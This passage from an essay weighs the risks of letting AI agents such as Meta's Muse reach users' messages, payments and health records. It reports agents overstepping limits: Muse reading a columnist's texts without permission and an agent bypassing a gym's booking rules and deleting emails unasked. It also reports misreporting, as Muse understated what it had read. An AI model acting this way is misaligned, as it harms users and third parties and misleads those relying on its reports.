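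This argument depends on users knowing what they have permitted. Jason Aten, the columnist who says he refused Muse access to his texts, discovered it had access when it suggested turning a conversation with his podcast co-host into a column. It also flagged a message from his editor. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Muse told him that it had seen only his notifications, but he found that its syncing had reached row 187,462 of his message database. The row number suggests that the software had read the database itself, though it isn't a count of messages.

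Matt Fredrikson, the founder of Gray Swan, told CBS News that users should ask an agent for a plain-language summary of what it did. Meta also suggests asking Muse what it can access. But when Aten asked, the answer was apparently wrong. A log kept by separate software would be better evidence, though it would help only if users read it.

Meta also has a financial interest in wide access. The Week's *Muse* reports that the company plans to take a small fee on everything people buy through the agent. Alex Stamos, Meta's former security chief, calls it "totally insane" to give an agent access to so much personal data.

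### Objecting to the access itself

Whittaker's argument starts from how a phone's operating system keeps applications apart. For example, she told Computer Weekly that Signal can't read a user's calendar. Signal also encrypts messages so that only the sender's and recipients' devices can read them. An agent that arranges dinner with friends has to get around this separation, because it needs the calendar, the messages and perhaps a credit card in one context.

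Signal's Meredith Whittaker says giving AI agents access to secure apps means "breaking the blood-brain barrier" between the application and the operating system (The Star, *AI agents ‘perilous’ for secure apps such as Signal, Whittaker says*, 2026). Someone who hijacks the agent can read the messages without breaking the encryption. She also accuses operating system vendors of "hollowing out" Signal's ability to guarantee privacy by building agents into their platforms (The Next Web, *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*).

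Her argument is strongest for agents that are part of the operating system or run without a sandbox on the user's computer. It is weaker for an agent that holds a token for one email account. Encryption has also never protected a message from a recipient who shows it to someone else. But an agent could share much more, because it can copy years of conversations without anyone choosing which ones to reveal.

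She proposes, among other remedies, giving app developers a way to opt out of agents' access, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks*. Signal could then block agents from its chats even if a participant wanted to use one. This conflicts with Meta's position that each user should decide.

Privacy International worries that agents will create new datasets about people and store them "beyond your reach", in the cloud and across the provider's services. Companies may later find new commercial uses for the data, and governments may demand it. Privacy International also objects that OpenAI trained its models on ordinary users' data by default. Meta also trains on users' data by default, although it removes details such as names and phone numbers and lets users opt out.

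Meta says a user can reset Muse to delete all her Muse data. That answers part of the objection, but a reset can't recall an email the agent has sent, and it probably can't remove what a model has already learned from her data.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, also warns that assistants could manipulate users or make them rely too heavily on a fallible technology. *Advanced AI Assistants*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, quotes the Institute's conclusion that the law of England and Wales gives people too little protection, and that the harms will become harder to manage as assistants become part of daily life. If that is right, regulators should act before millions of people organize their lives around one provider's agent.

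Lindsay Owens, a consumer protection expert, gave CBS News an example of how a provider's interests might affect an assistant. Shoppers who used Walmart's agent, Sparky, had baskets almost 40% larger than those who browsed normally. The difference isn't strong evidence of manipulation, since people who planned to buy more may have been more likely to use Sparky.

### Whether models will become resistant enough

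Willison gave his advice in June 2025. The best models now resist nearly all the attacks in some fixed tests, though they may not resist new attacks. The Freedom of the Press Foundation also acknowledges that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have made progress.

How much resistance is enough depends on what the user stands to lose. As a rough rule, access is worthwhile if

p < B / L,

where p is the yearly chance of a serious failure, B is the yearly benefit and L is the average loss from such a failure. Suppose the agent saves a user an hour a week, which she values at $20, so B is about $1,000. If L is $20,000, she should accept the access only if p is below 5%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured p for a typical user. The rule also ignores her friends' losses, and many people couldn't put a price on the exposure of a psychiatric report.

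Making agents harder to hijack would weaken the part of Whittaker's argument that assumes attackers can hijack them. It wouldn't affect her concern that the operating system's vendor controls access to private messages. It also wouldn't prevent accidents like the one in Yue's inbox.

### Whether harm can be limited or reversed

An Australian case from August 2026 shows that an agent can do damage without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate, citing ABC News, describes an assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. The user wanted the booking but hadn't explicitly approved this way of getting it.

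Ordinary requests can cause similar trouble. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that is told to organize old emails, decides that many have expired, and deletes them without asking. In another of their examples, an agent meant to clean up expired logs also deletes normal ones.

Supporters of connected agents can reply that good design makes many of these mistakes reversible. An agent that can only archive emails can't delete them, and a one-time card number limits what a dishonest shop can charge. *Data protection and privacy risks*, by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend up to a fixed amount and requires it to ask before spending more. Such a limit reduces L in the rule above, so the user can tolerate a higher chance of failure.

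Disclosure is much harder to reverse. The user can't replace her medical history as she could a stolen card number, and she can't make a stranger forget it. Revoking the agent's access prevents further leaks but doesn't delete copies that someone else already has.

Another company may also decide whether the user can recover from a mistake. Hindustan Times cites a CNN report about a New York venture capitalist whose agent, Instinct, checked the restaurant booking service Resy "hundreds of times every hour of the day". Resy banned him. Asking him to approve each reservation wouldn't have helped, because the problem was the constant checking. Limiting how much an agent can do in a given time, as the joint guidance recommends, probably would have helped. Amazon has blocked Muse from its site altogether.

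### Consent for other people's data

A user can agree to let an agent read her messages, but many of those messages came from other people. Aten's co-host and editor presumably didn't know that Muse might read what they sent him. The Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) points out that access to an inbox may involve processing data about correspondents who have never used the service. The organizations involved should consider what data the agent needs, what legal basis they have for processing it, and how to inform the correspondents.

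The ICO takes a similar position. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), its chief executive says "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta has agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The statement doesn't explain how someone who only sent an email to a Muse user could exercise that control. Users can tell Muse to forget a person, but the choice is the user's, and the person may not know that Muse has information about them.

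A reasonable reply is that people have never had much control over messages they send. Recipients store them with email providers, let spam filters scan them, and sometimes let a secretary read them. UK data protection law also generally exempts what individuals do for purely personal reasons, so a user probably doesn't need her friends' permission to connect a private inbox to an agent. The company that runs the agent isn't exempt, but it could rely on legal grounds other than consent.

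However, an agent can do more with the messages than a spam filter does. It can combine a friend's messages with calendar entries and photos, remember what it infers, and reveal it to someone else. techUK's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI* lists this concentration of data among the regulator's concerns, along with agents that process more personal information than a task requires. The agent's behaviour can also change after people have got used to it. According to The Legal 500, an update that adds a new data source or reduces human oversight may require a fresh legal assessment.

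The case for wider access is stronger when the agent uses other people's messages only to help the user reply to them. It is much weaker when the agent builds lasting profiles of those people, or when a work inbox contains clients' secrets that the user has no right to share.

### Who pays for a mistake

US law limits a credit card holder's loss from unauthorized charges to $50, so the cardholder's protection depends on whether an agent's purchase counts as authorized. Douglas J. Wood, a technology lawyer, told CBS News that giving an agent card details makes it an authorized user. If the agent misreads its instructions or overspends, he expects the card issuer to argue that the customer authorized the agent, and he believes the customer would have no right to federal loss protection. This is one lawyer's opinion, not a court ruling, and it is less clear how the argument would apply if a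 criminal had hijacked the agent.

Meta partly addresses this problem through Link, a payment service that Muse can use. Meta says Link covers damaged or lost items and price drops, and guarantees returns on eligible purchases, so a user who receives an unwanted pair of shoes may get her money back. In the announcement, Meta doesn't mention compensation for a leaked email or a bank payment to a fraudster.

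In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights argues that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to those who deploy their systems. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. For Muse, that would often be Meta, which controls the model, the VM and the wording of the approval requests. Responsibility for OpenClaw is less obvious, because a company may supply the model, volunteers may write the skills, and the user may turn off the sandbox.

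The UK's Competition and Markets Authority had Meta make Muse's terms fairer, according to TechRadar's *‘Privacy must be built into consumer-facing agentic products’*. The Legal 500 reports that financial firms remain responsible for their obligations when they rely on someone else's agent. Neither development clearly helps the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list. That person never agreed to anyone's terms and may never have learned why it happened.

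### Four uses compared

The ratings in this table are the author's own reasoning, based on the evidence above rather than on a measurement.

| Use | Benefit of personal access | Worst plausible outcome | Can the user reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | Low, since most of the information is public | She acts on false information | Usually, if she checks before acting |
| Inbox triage | High for a large backlog | An attacker copies the mailbox, or the agent permanently deletes mail | Archiving yes, deletion sometimes, leaks no |
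| Paying bills | Moderate, mostly from avoiding late fees | A large payment goes to a fraudster | Sometimes, depending on the bank and the payment method |
| Handling health records | High for someone with several conditions or medicines | A diagnosis leaks, or an error leads to the wrong treatment | No for a leak, and perhaps not for the error |

The next table is also the author's reasoning. None of the views' supporters has taken a position on all four uses, so the author inferred what each view would allow from their general statements.

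| Use | Avoid main accounts | Connect and contain | Object to broad access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public research | Yes, in a sandbox without accounts | Yes | Yes, without a lasting profile of the user |
| Inbox triage | At most reading, with no way to send data out | Reading and sorting, with approval before sending | Only messages the user selects |
| Paying bills | No, the user pays | Preparing payments, with approval for each one | Individual bills, without access to the whole bank account |
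| Handling health records | No | Yes, if the user connects them | Only on a device the user controls, with software that outsiders can inspect |

There is little disagreement about using agents for public research, because they don't need the user's accounts. The entry for inbox triage under "avoid main accounts" fits Willison's advice better than the Australian Signals Directorate's, which is to keep agents to non-sensitive tasks and would rule out most real inboxes.

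The case for granting some access seems strongest for inbox triage, because the work is tedious and the agent can do much of it without sending or deleting anything. A user could let the agent read and archive newsletters but reserve sending and permanent deletion for herself. She would still risk a leak unless the agent had no other way to send data out.

An agent seems less necessary for paying bills. Direct debits already pay regular bills, and the bank's normal rules for mistakes cover them. This fits the joint guidance's suggestion to look for a simpler solution first. An agent could still help with irregular bills by reading each one, checking it against earlier bills and preparing the payment. Approving a few payments a month takes little time, so there is little reason to let the agent pay without asking.

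Health records are the hardest case because the benefit and the possible harm are both large. An agent that has no record of a user's diabetes can give her bad advice, but giving it her complete records means it could leak them, including facts about inherited conditions that also concern her relatives. For many questions, she could instead paste in a list of her diagnoses and medicines, which would probably give the agent most of what it needs and expose far less. She might, however, leave out an old test result that matters.
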